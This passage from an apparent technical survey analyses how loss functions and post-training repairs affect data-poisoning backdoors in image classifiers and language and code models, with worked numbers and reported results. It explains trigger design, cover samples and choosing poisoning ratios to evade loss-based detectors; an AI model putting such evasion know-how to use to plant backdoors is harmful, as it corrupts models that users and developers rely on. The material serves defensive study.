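To stop the margin from growing, a method has to make the gradient vanish or change sign at some finite margin. Label smoothing does this by changing the target. With ten classes and a smoothing level of 0.1, the training program takes 0.1 of the probability away from the label and spreads it evenly over all ten classes. The label's target becomes 0.91 and every other class gets 0.01. The gradient with respect to each logit is the model's probability minus the target, so it is zero when the model gives the label exactly 0.91. The margin at that point is

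ln(0.91 / 0.01) = ln 91 ≈ 4.5

If the model is more confident than this, training lowers the label's logit. At p = 0.99, the gradient on that logit has magnitude 0.08. Ordinary cross-entropy would still raise the logit at that point, with a gradient of magnitude 0.01.

Label smoothing has little effect on badly fitted samples. For the patched horse with p = 0.006, it reduces the size of the label-logit gradient only from 0.994 to 0.904, and the loss remains unbounded. Label smoothing limits confidence, which mean absolute error does not do, but it keeps the large gradient on badly fitted samples that mean absolute error removes. Deceptive cross-entropy includes label smoothing.

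This calculation gives no reason to expect a lower ASR from smoothing alone. If the model reaches the smoothed target on every sample, it favours "horse" over "dog" by 4.5 logits on a clean horse image and "dog" over "horse" by 4.5 on a patched one, so the patch shifts the gap by 9 logits. Confidence on the poisoned sample drops to 0.91, but the ASR depends only on the predicted class, which stays the same.

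The label-smoothed backdoor attack, tested in *MM-BD*, shows how an attacker can even benefit from modest confidence. The attacker uses several triggers and changes the label of each poisoned image only with a certain probability, but does not soften the targets, as the name might suggest. Suppose 40% of patched horses get the label "dog" and the rest keep "horse". The best margin for "dog" is then ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.4, and the model still answers "horse". But if the margin is −5 without the patch, the patch must add 4.6 logits to bring it up to −0.4. If a second patch adds the same amount and their effects add up, the two together add 9.2 logits, and "dog" wins by 4.2. In experiments on CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.16% of the data gave an attack success rate of 82%, and poisoning 1% gave 99.9%.

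Logit clipping limits confidence in a different way. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* caps the length of the logit vector, so the loss has a lower bound as well as an upper one, however large the raw logits become. With ten classes and a maximum length of 5, the most confident possible prediction puts the label's logit 5.3 above those of nine equal competitors, which gives a label probability of 0.956 and a loss of 0.045.

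Clipping shortens the logit vector without changing its direction, so the highest logit stays the highest. Clipping the logits of a trained backdoored model would therefore leave every prediction, and so the ASR, unchanged. Clipping can help only by changing what the model learns during training, and even then gradients can rotate the logit vector towards "dog".

The evidence for logit clipping comes from experiments with label noise. These used a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with five runs per setting. When half of the labels could be randomly flipped, clipping raised the test accuracy of cross-entropy from 70.9% to 84.4%. With real mistakes by human annotators, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.1%. The setting closest to an attack used systematic errors, such as labelling trucks as automobiles with a probability of 40%, and clipping raised accuracy from 78.3% to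 86.9%. But no patch distinguished the mislabelled trucks from the correctly labelled ones, so the network had no easy rule for predicting which label a truck would have. A trigger provides such a rule, and the accuracy gains don't show whether clipping would stop a network from learning it.

The paper attributes the improvement from clipping to the upper bound on the loss, but clipping also helped mean absolute error, which is already bounded. Accuracy with that loss rose from 75.7% to 86.1% with random flips and from 56.7% to 83.7% with systematic errors. A new upper bound can hardly be the main reason for gains that large. The limit on confidence may have helped, or the clipped logits may have kept p away from zero, where the gradient of mean absolute error vanishes and learning stalls. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

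### Limiting activations after training

Methods that repair a model after training have stronger results against actual backdoors. Most image classifiers use ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged, with no upper limit. Suppose the neuron that detects the patch has an activation of 6 on triggered images and zero on clean ones, and that this activation supplies the patch's 10 logits. If the defender caps the activation at 2, the patch contributes only 3.3 logits. The model then classifies a patched horse as "horse" again, by a margin of 1.7 logits, and the cap changes nothing on clean images.

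The defender doesn't know which neurons respond to the trigger, so the repair method in *MM-BD* sets a separate upper limit on the activation of each neuron (or each filter, in a convolutional layer). It makes the limits as low as it can while keeping the logits on a small set of clean images nearly unchanged, without changing the trained weights. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023) added an explicit penalty on the largest margins. In each round, its method searches for images with extreme margins and then lowers the activation limits to reduce those margins.

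They compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with 50 clean images per class. The figures are average ASRs:

| Trigger | No repair | Activation limits | Activation limits with margin penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.4% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Blended patch | 95.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Clean-label attack | 94.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Chessboard pattern over the whole image | 99.3% | 81.8% | 26.2% |

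With the margin penalty, the BadNets classifiers gave the correct class for 83.6% of the triggered images, so the attack failed. Their clean accuracy fell modestly, from 91.6% to 88.4%. For most triggers, though, the margin penalty added little to what the activation limits had already achieved.

The chessboard pattern is the exception, because activation limits work best when a trigger produces unusually large activations in individual neurons. This trigger changes pixels across the whole image, but by only 3/255 of their range. According to *MM-BD*, it raises the activations of many neurons slightly instead of a few strongly. No single activation looks excessive, so a cap high enough to leave clean images unaffected also leaves much of the trigger's effect in place. The detector can still find the backdoor because the many small contributions add up to an abnormal margin. The margin penalty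 helps because it acts on that sum, but the results varied widely between classifiers, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. Wang, Miller and Kesidis reduced the ASR to 0.5% by keeping both versions of the network and treating a disagreement between them as a sign of a trigger.

The repair also worked on models that an attacker had fine-tuned to hide the abnormal margin by minimising the target class's margin. The activation limits reduced the average ASR on these models to 2.3%, with a clean accuracy of 85.8%. The repair defeats the backdoor by selectively reducing the trigger's influence. If a method instead halves every logit, the trigger's 10 logits become 5 and the horse's 5 become 2.5, so the model still predicts the target class, but with less confidence.

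These experiments limit margins after training, using clean data. Wang, Miller and Kesidis leave open for future work whether a margin penalty would also reduce overfitting during training.

A defence can even succeed by making a model more confident. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues first estimate which class the attacker is targeting. They then fine-tune the model on a few clean images from the other classes, requiring the target class's logit to be below the highest other logit by at least a fixed margin. In the earlier example, this raises the lead of "horse" over "dog", so the patch must shift the logits further to change the prediction.

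They tested this step on a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor, using clean images amounting to 0.6% of the data and a low learning rate, so that ordinary fine-tuning would not remove the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) only from 98.9% to 92.7%. Requiring a lead of 1, 5 or 10 logits reduced it to 69.6%, 36.0% and 4.8% respectively, while clean accuracy stayed above 96%. The complete method also prunes the connections to the target class that changed most. Over nine attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average ASR from 96.8% to 0.5% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

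This depends on fine-tuning without the poisoned samples. While they remain in the training data, a larger lead for clean horses only means the model has to learn a stronger patch to fit the poisoned samples.

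## How do bounded losses discount badly fitted samples, and at what cost?

The common bounded losses differ from cross-entropy in how they treat samples whose labels the model still gives a low probability p. Replacing cross-entropy with another loss f(p) changes only the size of each sample's gradient at the logits, not its direction. The cross-entropy gradient is multiplied by the sample weight, −f′(p) × p, which is 1 for cross-entropy.

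### From cross-entropy to mean absolute error

Mean absolute error, again in its halved form 1 − p, has a slope of −1 at every p, so it weights each sample by p relative to cross-entropy. For a sample with p = 0.01, the gradient on the logits is therefore 1% as large as it would be under cross-entropy.

Generalized cross-entropy is (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1. Its upper bound is 1/q, and its sample weight is p^q. It equals mean absolute error at q = 1 and approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0.

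Taylor cross-entropy covers the same ground in whole steps. It starts from the series for the logarithm,

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

and keeps only the first t terms. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, describe it as one more way to interpolate between the two losses, since a single term gives mean absolute error and each further term brings the loss closer to cross-entropy. Differentiating the t terms gives a geometric series, and the sample weight comes out as 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ, or roughly tp when p is small. The upper bound is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t.

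Symmetric cross-entropy is a weighted sum of cross-entropy and the bounded loss 1 − p. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023) gives it as (1 − s)(−log p) + s(1 − p), where s sets the mixture. Although it is classed as a robust loss, its cross-entropy term leaves it with no upper bound. Its sample weight is 1 − s + sp, which never drops below 1 − s.

| Loss | Upper bound | Sample weight | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 |
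|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean absolute error (halved) | 1 | p | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Generalized, q = 0.7 | 1.43 | pᵠ | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Generalized, q = 0.1 | 10 | pᵠ | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Taylor, 2 terms | 1.5 | 1 − (1 − p)² | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Taylor, 6 terms | 2.45 | 1 − (1 − p)⁶ | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Symmetric, s = 0.5 | none | 0.5 + 0.5p | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

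A bounded loss does not necessarily discount badly fitted samples strongly. Generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.1 can't exceed 10, yet at p = 0.01 it keeps 63% of the cross-entropy gradient, more than the unbounded symmetric cross-entropy keeps. The bound guarantees only that the weight falls to zero as p approaches zero, and with a small q the weight gets close to zero only at values of p too low to matter much.

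Multiplying these weights by 1 − p gives the label-logit gradients. Under symmetric cross-entropy they are 0.10, 0.38 and 0.50, so the worst-fitted sample still has the most influence. The half-fitted sample has the most influence under mean absolute error. *Active Negative Loss* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) places partially Huberised cross-entropy, which clips part of the gradient, between the same two endpoints.

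### The symmetry theorem

The theorem of Ghosh and colleagues on random label errors takes only a few lines to prove. It applies to symmetric losses, whose values for all K possible labels add up to the same constant C whatever the model predicts. For 1 − p the constant is K − 1, because the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose now that each training label is wrong with probability η, and that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes. Take an image whose true label would give a loss of L. The other labels have losses that add up to C − L, so the expected loss with the noisy label is

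(1 − η)L + [η/(K − 1)](C − L) = ηC/(K − 1) + [1 − ηK/(K − 1)]L

Averaging over all images gives the same relation between a classifier's expected loss on noisy data and on clean data. The first term on the right is the same for every classifier, and the factor in front of L is positive as long as η is below (K − 1)/K. The noise then shifts and shrinks every classifier's expected loss without changing their order, so the classifier with the lowest expected loss on clean data also has the lowest on noisy data.

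With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, the right-hand side is 0.4 + 0.556L. It ranges from 0.4 for a classifier that is always right and certain to 0.956 for one that is always wrong and certain. The ranking of classifiers stays the same until 90% of the labels are wrong, when the correct label is no more common than any other.

The proof relies on the constant sum, not on the bound. If a loss is never negative, a constant sum implies a bound, since no single value can exceed the total. But a bounded loss need not have a constant sum. The sum for generalized cross-entropy varies with the prediction, so Zhang and Sabuncu could prove only a limit on the damage from label noise. With ten classes and 40% noise, their formula shows that a model minimizing the loss on noisy labels has a loss on clean labels at most 0.11 above the best possible when q = 0.7, where the maximum loss is 1.43. When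 q = 0.1, the limit is 5.6 out of a maximum of 10, which is a weak guarantee. A loss that can be negative may have a constant sum without being bounded. Lemire Paquin and colleagues study one such loss, the multi-class unhinged loss, which is the average of all the logits minus the label's logit.

Cross-entropy fails the condition, but it can handle noisy labels better than the theorem might suggest. If the model is flexible enough and the data unlimited, the prediction that minimises cross-entropy matches the frequencies of the noisy labels. At 40% noise that means 0.6 for the true class and 0.044 for each of the others, so the true class still has the highest probability. In practice, the problem is that a network memorises individual wrong labels in a finite training set. Mean absolute error is also vulnerable to this, because its lowest possible value on a finite set is zero, and a network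 reaches it by reproducing every training label, including the wrong ones.

Only 5% of the labels in the running example are wrong, far below the 90% limit, but a trigger still violates the assumptions about the noise.

| Assumption of the theorem | The patched photographs |
|---|---|
| Every image has the same chance of a wrong label | The chance is 100% with the patch and zero without it |
| A wrong label is equally likely to be any other class | It is always "dog" |
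| Training finds the global minimum of the expected loss | Nobody can guarantee this for a deep network, with or without a patch |

Ghosh and colleagues also prove two weaker results, both of which require that the best classifier has zero loss on clean data. One lets the label error rate vary from image to image, but it must stay below (K − 1)/K for every image, and for a patched horse it is 1. The other lets the error rate depend on the class, provided that each wrong label is less common than the right one. The label counts meet this condition, since only about 278 of the 5,000 horses (5.6%) are labelled "dog". But the result also assumes that errors fall at random within the class, and here the mislabelled horses are exactly those with the patch. A clean-label attack has no wrong labels, so the theorem holds trivially and offers no protection.

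Even if the theorem did apply, its conclusion would not rule out a backdoor. Ghosh and colleagues call a loss noise-tolerant if training on noisy labels leads to the same accuracy on clean data as training on clean labels. A classifier can have that accuracy and still label every patched image "dog", as long as it labels every clean image correctly.

One backdoor comes close to fitting the theory. In the attack by Souly and colleagues, random tokens follow the trigger phrase. If the attacker draws each token uniformly from the vocabulary, the factor in front of L is exactly zero, and the average gradient of a symmetric loss is zero whatever the model predicts. Cross-entropy would train the model to spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary, while with mean absolute error the model could learn only chance patterns in the sample. But with a vocabulary of that size, a model trained with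 mean absolute error would barely learn anything from normal text either.

### Slow learning with many classes

A loss that discounts poisoned samples because their p is low also discounts correctly labelled photographs that the model has not yet learned to recognise. At the start of training the model fits every sample badly, and the fit is worse with more classes.

Suppose that an untrained model gives each of K classes the probability 1/K. Let the log-odds of the label, log(p/(1 − p)), rise at each step by the label-logit gradient, as in the earlier two-class model with a = 1. The number of steps until p reaches one half is then:

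| Number of classes | Cross-entropy | Generalized, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| 100 | 6 | 39 | 108 |
| 100,000 | 13 | about 4,500 | about 100,000 |

The time grows with the logarithm of the number of classes under cross-entropy, and in direct proportion to the number of classes under mean absolute error. The number of classes in the last row is about the size of a language model's vocabulary. In a real network, training on one sample also helps fit others in its class, so these times are not predictions, but they show why a loss that works on ten classes can fail on a hundred.

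In 2018, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, with no wrong labels. With mean absolute error, the best test accuracy over 2,000 epochs was 38.3%. With cross-entropy, the network passed that accuracy after seven epochs. Slow learning is a worse problem for their truncated loss, because with a threshold of 0.5 nearly every sample has zero gradient at the start. They addressed this by alternating between choosing which samples to keep and training on those.

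Ou and Zhang repeated the comparison with clean labels and also measured training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with mean absolute error reached 91.9% test accuracy, close to the 93.0% it reached with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, it reached 9.9% with mean absolute error and 71.0% with cross-entropy. Its training accuracy with mean absolute error was also low, at 10.3%. The same network had fitted the training images almost perfectly with cross-entropy, so it had enough capacity, but with mean absolute error its parameters moved too little before the learning rate decayed.

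A loss can also underfit because its gradient fades too soon. Normalized cross-entropy divides the loss for the given label by the sum of the losses for all labels, which makes it symmetric. According to Ou and Zhang, its gradient is largest at the start and then shrinks much faster than cross-entropy's as the fit improves. On clean CIFAR-100, it reached 29.7% accuracy. Mean absolute error has a gradient that is tiny at the start and peaks later. Adding the two losses together raised accuracy to 68.3%, far above either loss alone.

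Ou and Zhang also found a more direct remedy, which was to stretch the bell-shaped gradient curve of mean absolute error along the log-odds axis according to the number of classes, so that untrained samples no longer fall in its flat tail. On 400 classes of WebVision, a large collection of web photographs with noisy labels, this raised accuracy from 0.25% to 71.9%, compared with 70.2% for cross-entropy, though each figure comes from a single run.

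The stretching also removes much of the discount. With the settings for 400 classes, a sample at p = 0.01 has the gradient that mean absolute error would normally assign at p = 0.24. This raises its gradient from 4% to about three quarters of the curve's peak. The gradient for the patched horse labelled "dog", at p = 0.006, rises nearly as much.

### Why random errors lose ground during training

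The robustness of these losses must therefore depend on clean and wrongly labelled samples having different values of p for most of training. Ou and Zhang explain how this difference arises. They call their analysis a curriculum view because each loss implicitly sets an order in which samples matter.

The network learns clean samples of a class quickly because they share features, so their gradients point in similar directions. It learns random errors slowly because they have no shared features. Under mean absolute error, a sample's influence is proportional to p(1 − p), which rises with p until p reaches one half. Samples whose p rises early therefore gain influence, which raises their p further. Wrongly labelled samples lose influence, and what the network learns from the clean samples then lowers their p further. Ou and Zhang observed that the log-odds of wrongly labelled CIFAR-10 samples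 kept falling under mean absolute error but kept rising under cross-entropy.

They summarised this as the ratio of the average label-logit gradient of the clean samples to that of the wrongly labelled ones. With labels from human annotators on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.53 for cross-entropy and 1.32 for mean absolute error. Compared with training on clean labels, accuracy fell by 28.5 percentage points with cross-entropy and by 10.4 with mean absolute error. The ratio doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because another bounded loss, asymmetric generalized cross-entropy, had a ratio of 1.28 and its accuracy still fell by 21.7 points.

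The advantage is also temporary, because the gradients of clean samples shrink under mean absolute error too once the network has learned them. When Ou and Zhang trained a network on handwritten digits with mean absolute error and a constant learning rate for long enough, it overfitted the wrong labels, as it does with cross-entropy. They also made cross-entropy look robust just by raising or lowering the learning rate. Neither result contradicts the symmetry theorem, which concerns only the minimum of the expected loss.

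This discounting relies on the network fitting mislabeled samples more slowly than clean ones, which it does when the wrong labels have nothing in common. Patched photographs all share the patch, so the network may learn them as fast as a clean class.

### Label-noise benchmarks in 2026

Lemire Paquin and colleagues recently compared robust losses and offered a different approach, which makes any loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all K possible labels. Applying this to cross-entropy gives the unhinged loss.

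The unhinged loss has a label-logit gradient of 1 − 1/K for every sample, however well the model fits it. It resists noise by keeping the gradients of well-fitted samples from shrinking, whereas mean absolute error shrinks the gradients of badly fitted ones. In the running example, the patched photographs' share of the total gradient would stay at 5% instead of rising to 98% as it did under cross-entropy.

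Because the unhinged loss can fall without limit as the logits grow, Lemire Paquin and colleagues divide the logit vector by its length. With ten classes, this keeps the loss between about −0.95 and 0.95. They also mix the unhinged loss with mean absolute error to form α-MAE. With ten classes and logit vectors of length 1, the probability p of the labelled class can only range from 0.04 to 0.24, so no sample reaches the region where the gradient of mean absolute error vanishes.

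The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. "Random" means that 40% of the labels are uniformly random errors. "Systematic" means that labels change to a similar class with a probability of up to 40%.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | Random | Systematic | CIFAR-100, clean | Random | Systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 47.8 | 45.5 |
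| Mean absolute error | 88.8 | 84.3 | 58.7 | 16.7 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Generalized | 93.5 | 74.3 | 75.3 | 61.4 | 56.4 | 40.2 |
| Symmetric | 93.0 | 87.9 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 48.4 | 44.9 |
| Unhinged | 93.0 | 86.2 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 59.9 | 42.6 |
| α-MAE | 92.6 | 88.2 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 42.0 |

The newer losses give large gains on random errors and, unlike mean absolute error, lose little accuracy on clean data. The gains nearly vanish on systematic errors, which are closer to an attack. Compared with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, α-MAE is 1.6 points ahead and mean absolute error is 17 points behind. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy had the highest accuracy of the ten losses tested. The tuning may have contributed to these results, because Lemire Paquin and colleagues chose the settings for each loss at 80% random noise and reused them in all other tests.

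The learning-rate schedule mattered more than the choice of loss. The figures in the table come from a rate that declines gradually. When the rate instead stayed constant until a tenfold drop near the end of training, α-MAE rose from 42.0% to 65.0% on CIFAR-100 with systematic errors, while cross-entropy rose from 45.5% to 49.1%. This supports Ou and Zhang's point that robustness depends on the path of training as well as on the loss, so a ranking of losses under a single schedule is hard to trust.

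Lemire Paquin and colleagues tested natural noise using labels from human annotators. On the noisiest set of these labels for CIFAR-10, α-MAE reached 81.3% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for the loss of Ye and colleagues, which combines two normalized losses. On CIFAR-100, α-MAE reached 59.4% and the combined loss reached 56.4%. On a 50-class part of WebVision, generalized cross-entropy, which is bounded, reached 59.4%, slightly below the 61.2% for ordinary cross-entropy. Symmetric cross-entropy, which is unbounded, reached 68.0%, and a symmetrized version of generalized cross-entropy reached 74.0%.

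### Probability-weighted losses for language models

Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a method from Wu and colleagues, in effect applies mean absolute error to each token. Li and colleagues test a family of losses, (1 − pᵅ)/α, which is generalized cross-entropy with α in place of q. Neither group was trying to protect against wrong labels. Wu and colleagues describe their weighting as the reverse of focal loss, an older method that emphasises hard examples, and argue that memorisation has replaced underfitting as the main problem in training.

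Bounded losses can work despite a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which would otherwise be expected to make them useless, because fine-tuning starts from a model that already predicts most tokens well. Li and colleagues found that the average label probability before fine-tuning largely determined which loss performed best. They scored mathematics and medicine by averaging over several benchmarks, and puzzles by exact match.

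| Task and model | Average p before fine-tuning | Score before | With cross-entropy | With the loss −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2% | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 21.9% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Text puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 0% | 35.2% | 0% |

On the puzzles, fine-tuning with the loss −p lowered a measure of how closely the model's output resembled the right answer from 44.9 to 10.2, whereas cross-entropy raised it to 82.5. Li and colleagues explain that when the model's predictions are wrong, a loss that favours probable tokens reinforces the errors. Across the family of losses, α = 0.1 worked best on the puzzles and values near 1 or above worked best on mathematics. In general instruction tuning, the better loss depended on model size, with cross-entropy ahead at 3 billion parameters and −p ahead at 14 billion.

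Wu and colleagues found the same division. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, helped with code: a 7-billion-parameter model solved 67.7% of the problems in a standard benchmark, compared with 54.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 62.2% before any fine-tuning. It hurt when the model had to learn new facts, because the loss discounts facts the model doesn't know just as it discounts mistakes. Accuracy on questions that people had typed into a search engine was 31.2% before fine-tuning, 36.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 30.1% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

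The weighting works only if it applies to each token separately. When Wu and colleagues weighted each answer by the probability of the whole answer, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 15.8% on mathematics, no better than the 15.9% it scored before fine-tuning. The probability of a long answer is so small that weighting by it leaves almost no training signal. Weighting by token gave 31.6%.

In the Dynamic Fine-Tuning experiments, ordinary fine-tuning raised the probabilities of almost all tokens, especially those that started lowest. Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised some and lowered others, so that many ended up near 0 or near 1. This resembles the way wrong image labels lose probability under mean absolute error, except that the tokens pushed down were mostly harmless ones such as "the", "let" and commas.

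There seems to be no published test of these losses on deliberately poisoned data. The nearest is *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026), which studies why small models can get worse at mathematics when trained on answers that a reward model rates highly. The damage appeared under both ordinary fine-tuning and Dynamic Fine-Tuning, so discounting improbable tokens did not remove it. Those answers were a poor match for the model, but nobody had tampered with them. *Objective Matters* (2026) compares how vulnerable models are to adversarial prompts after fine-tuning with six objectives, none of which weights tokens by their probability.

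In principle, the weighting should slow down an attack like the one that adds "or 1=1" to a database query. If the model gives the token "or" a probability of 0.001 at that point, the token's weight is also 0.001. The tokens after it are discounted much less, because a competent model already gives the second "1" a high probability after "or 1=". Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the low weight on the first inserted token, and it lasts only while the model gives that token a low probability after the trigger.

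## When does a bounded loss suppress a backdoor, and when does it strengthen one?

A bounded loss gives a sample little weight while the model assigns its label a low probability, and nearly full weight once that probability is high. This applies to clean and poisoned samples alike, so whether the loss suppresses a backdoor depends on which group the model fits better at that point in training.

### Hard and easy poisoned samples

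Suppose a training set has 950 clean and 50 poisoned samples, and assume for simplicity that all samples within a group have the same label probability p. As in the earlier example with patched photographs, we can sum the label-logit gradients to find the poisoned samples' share of the total. Generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7 multiplies each sample's cross-entropy gradient by p to the power 0.7.

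In the hard case, the model has partly learned the clean task and gives clean labels a probability of 0.6, but gives the attacker's labels only 0.01. Under cross-entropy, the clean samples contribute 950 × 0.4 = 380 and the poisoned ones 50 × 0.99 = 49.5, or 11.5% of the total. Under generalized cross-entropy, the clean samples contribute 266 and the poisoned ones 2, or 0.7% of the total.

In the easy case, the model has barely begun to learn the clean task, so p is 0.3 on clean samples, but the trigger has already raised it to 0.6 on poisoned ones. Switching to the bounded loss at this point increases the poisoned share.

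| Situation | Clean p | Poisoned p | Poisoned share, cross-entropy | Poisoned share, generalized, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ten classes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Hard | 0.6 | 0.01 | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| Easy | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.9% | 4.7% |

The switch multiplies the ratio of poisoned to clean gradient by

(poisoned p / clean p)^q

which is 0.057 in the hard case and 1.62 in the easy one. The factor is 1 when the two probabilities are equal, so the loss favours whichever group the model currently fits better, however small that group is. The discount can also be far larger than the boost. With ten classes, an untrained model starts at p = 0.1, so the boost can hardly exceed 10 to the power 0.7, which is 5. But if clean samples are at 0.999 and poisoned ones at 0.0001, the factor is 0.0016, a discount of more than 600-fold.

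The boost is only relative, because a sample weight of p to the power q never exceeds 1. In the easy case, the poisoned gradient falls from 20 to 14, but the clean gradient falls proportionally more, from 665 to 286. This still helps the attacker, because clean horses now pull the model less strongly away from calling a patched horse a dog. Many training programs also use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. This largely cancels a reduction that affects all samples equally, but preserves the change in proportions.

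A bounded loss also amplifies an early lead. It weights the groups of samples equally in an untrained network, but whichever group the network starts to fit first then gains weight, which increases its lead. Ou and Zhang described this feedback for clean images mixed with randomly mislabeled ones. With a backdoor, the poisoned samples can be the group that the network fits first.

### Do models learn poisoned samples early or late?

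Experiments on image classifiers mostly suggest that poisoned images are easier to fit than clean ones. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and trained a wide residual network with cross-entropy. In all nine runs, the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few epochs. For six attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It tended to fall fastest for the attacks with higher success rates, and it fell faster when the poisoning rate was raised.

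Their defence exploits this head start. Early in training, it reverses the gradient of any sample whose loss drops below 0.5 (p above 0.61). Clean samples then tend to stay near that loss, while many poisoned ones fall well below it. The defender sets aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss and later trains the model away from their labels. The lack of an upper bound on cross-entropy helps at this stage, because the push away from a label has size 1 − p and grows as p falls. With the loss 1 − p, the push would be p(1 − p), which fades as p approaches zero.

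Pretrained language models seem to learn in the opposite order. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-Fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-Trained Language Models*, divide fine-tuning into a moderate-fitting stage, when the model learns only the original task, and an overfitting stage, when it also learns the backdoor. Their defence tries to keep the model in the first stage by limiting its capacity, training time and learning rate. As described earlier, Yang and colleagues found a similar order in code models and call it early learning, a term from research on noisy labels. They found it in a dataset of 1,600 programming tasks, where the trigger was the word "bb" inserted three times, and in a larger code-repair dataset, where the trigger was the useless line "int VAR = 0;".

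In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recorded the loss of each CIFAR-10 image over many epochs. Depending on the attack, the model learned the poisoned images faster than clean ones, more slowly, or first more slowly and then faster. In the Narcissus attack, which adds an optimised pattern to a few correctly labelled images, the poisoned images had a higher loss than clean ones until epoch 10 and a lower one afterwards. A bounded loss would discount such images at first and then favour them over the clean ones.

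Their defence, BaDLoss, therefore makes no assumption about the direction. It compares the loss path of every training sample with the paths of 250 samples known to be clean, removes the 40% furthest from them, and retrains. In tests on CIFAR-10 against seven attacks, one at a time, it cut the average ASR from 79.2% to 4.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.1%. Anti-backdoor learning left the average ASR at 81.3% in the same tests, which Alex and colleagues attribute to its reliance on a low loss at one point in training.

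The papers measure different things. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports the training loss on poisoned samples, while Yang and colleagues count validation inputs where the model outputs the whole malicious fragment, which is a stricter test. Epochs also differ in size. Two epochs on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning expose the network to 10,000 poisoned images. At 5%, the highest rate used on the programming tasks, all 20 epochs of training expose the model to only 1,600 poisoned examples. So a code model that takes more epochs to learn its trigger may still have needed fewer poisoned examples than an image classifier.

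The effect of a bounded loss on a backdoor depends only on whether the model learns the poisoned samples before or after the clean ones, and this order differs between image classifiers and code models. An image classifier trained from scratch is still learning to recognise horses after two epochs, whereas a pretrained code model already writes decent programs after one.

### What decides the order

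Defences that rely on models fitting poisoned samples first can fail when there are few of those samples. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. Anti-backdoor learning identified 95% of the poisoned images when 5% of CIFAR-10 carried a patch, but only 2% when 0.3% (150 images) did. At 0.3%, the poisoned images still tended to have a lower loss than clean ones after ten epochs of ordinary training, but the gap was less distinct than at 5%. An undefended model still learned the backdoor from those 150 images, with an attack success rate of 99%.

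Alex and colleagues found that a random noise trigger blended into the pictures was harder to learn than clean images at low poisoning ratios and easier at high ones. They warn that an attacker might choose a ratio in between, so that the loss paths of the poisoned images match those of clean images. A bounded loss would then neither suppress nor strengthen the backdoor, because the factor that compares the two groups would stay near 1.

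An attacker can also make the model learn the backdoor more slowly by adding cover samples, which contain the trigger but keep their correct label. For example, if some patched horses are labelled "dog" and others "horse", the model gets conflicting evidence about whether to use the patch. Guo and colleagues compared the losses of randomly chosen poisoned and clean images after ten epochs. The poisoned image had the lower loss more than half the time in attacks without cover samples, but less than half the time in an attack with them. Cover samples therefore hide an attack from defences that look for a low loss, but a bounded loss would give the poisoned images less weight because their loss is relatively high.

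**The simplicity of the trigger.** Li, Koren and colleagues regard fast learning as an inherent weakness of backdoors, since a trigger that the model can't learn easily would need many more poisoned samples. Their data give this some support, because two of the three slowest attacks act on the network's internal features rather than through a visible pattern. But which triggers are simple appears to depend on the model. Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the code-repair data, about 47 examples, with either the useless line of code or a changed function name. On the model CodeT5, the useless line gave an ASR of 91% and the function name 0.04%. On CodeBERT, the useless line gave 47% and the function name 61%. At 0.5% poisoning, both triggers exceeded 86% on both models. These are success rates after training, not learning speeds, but they make it hard to call either trigger simpler in general.

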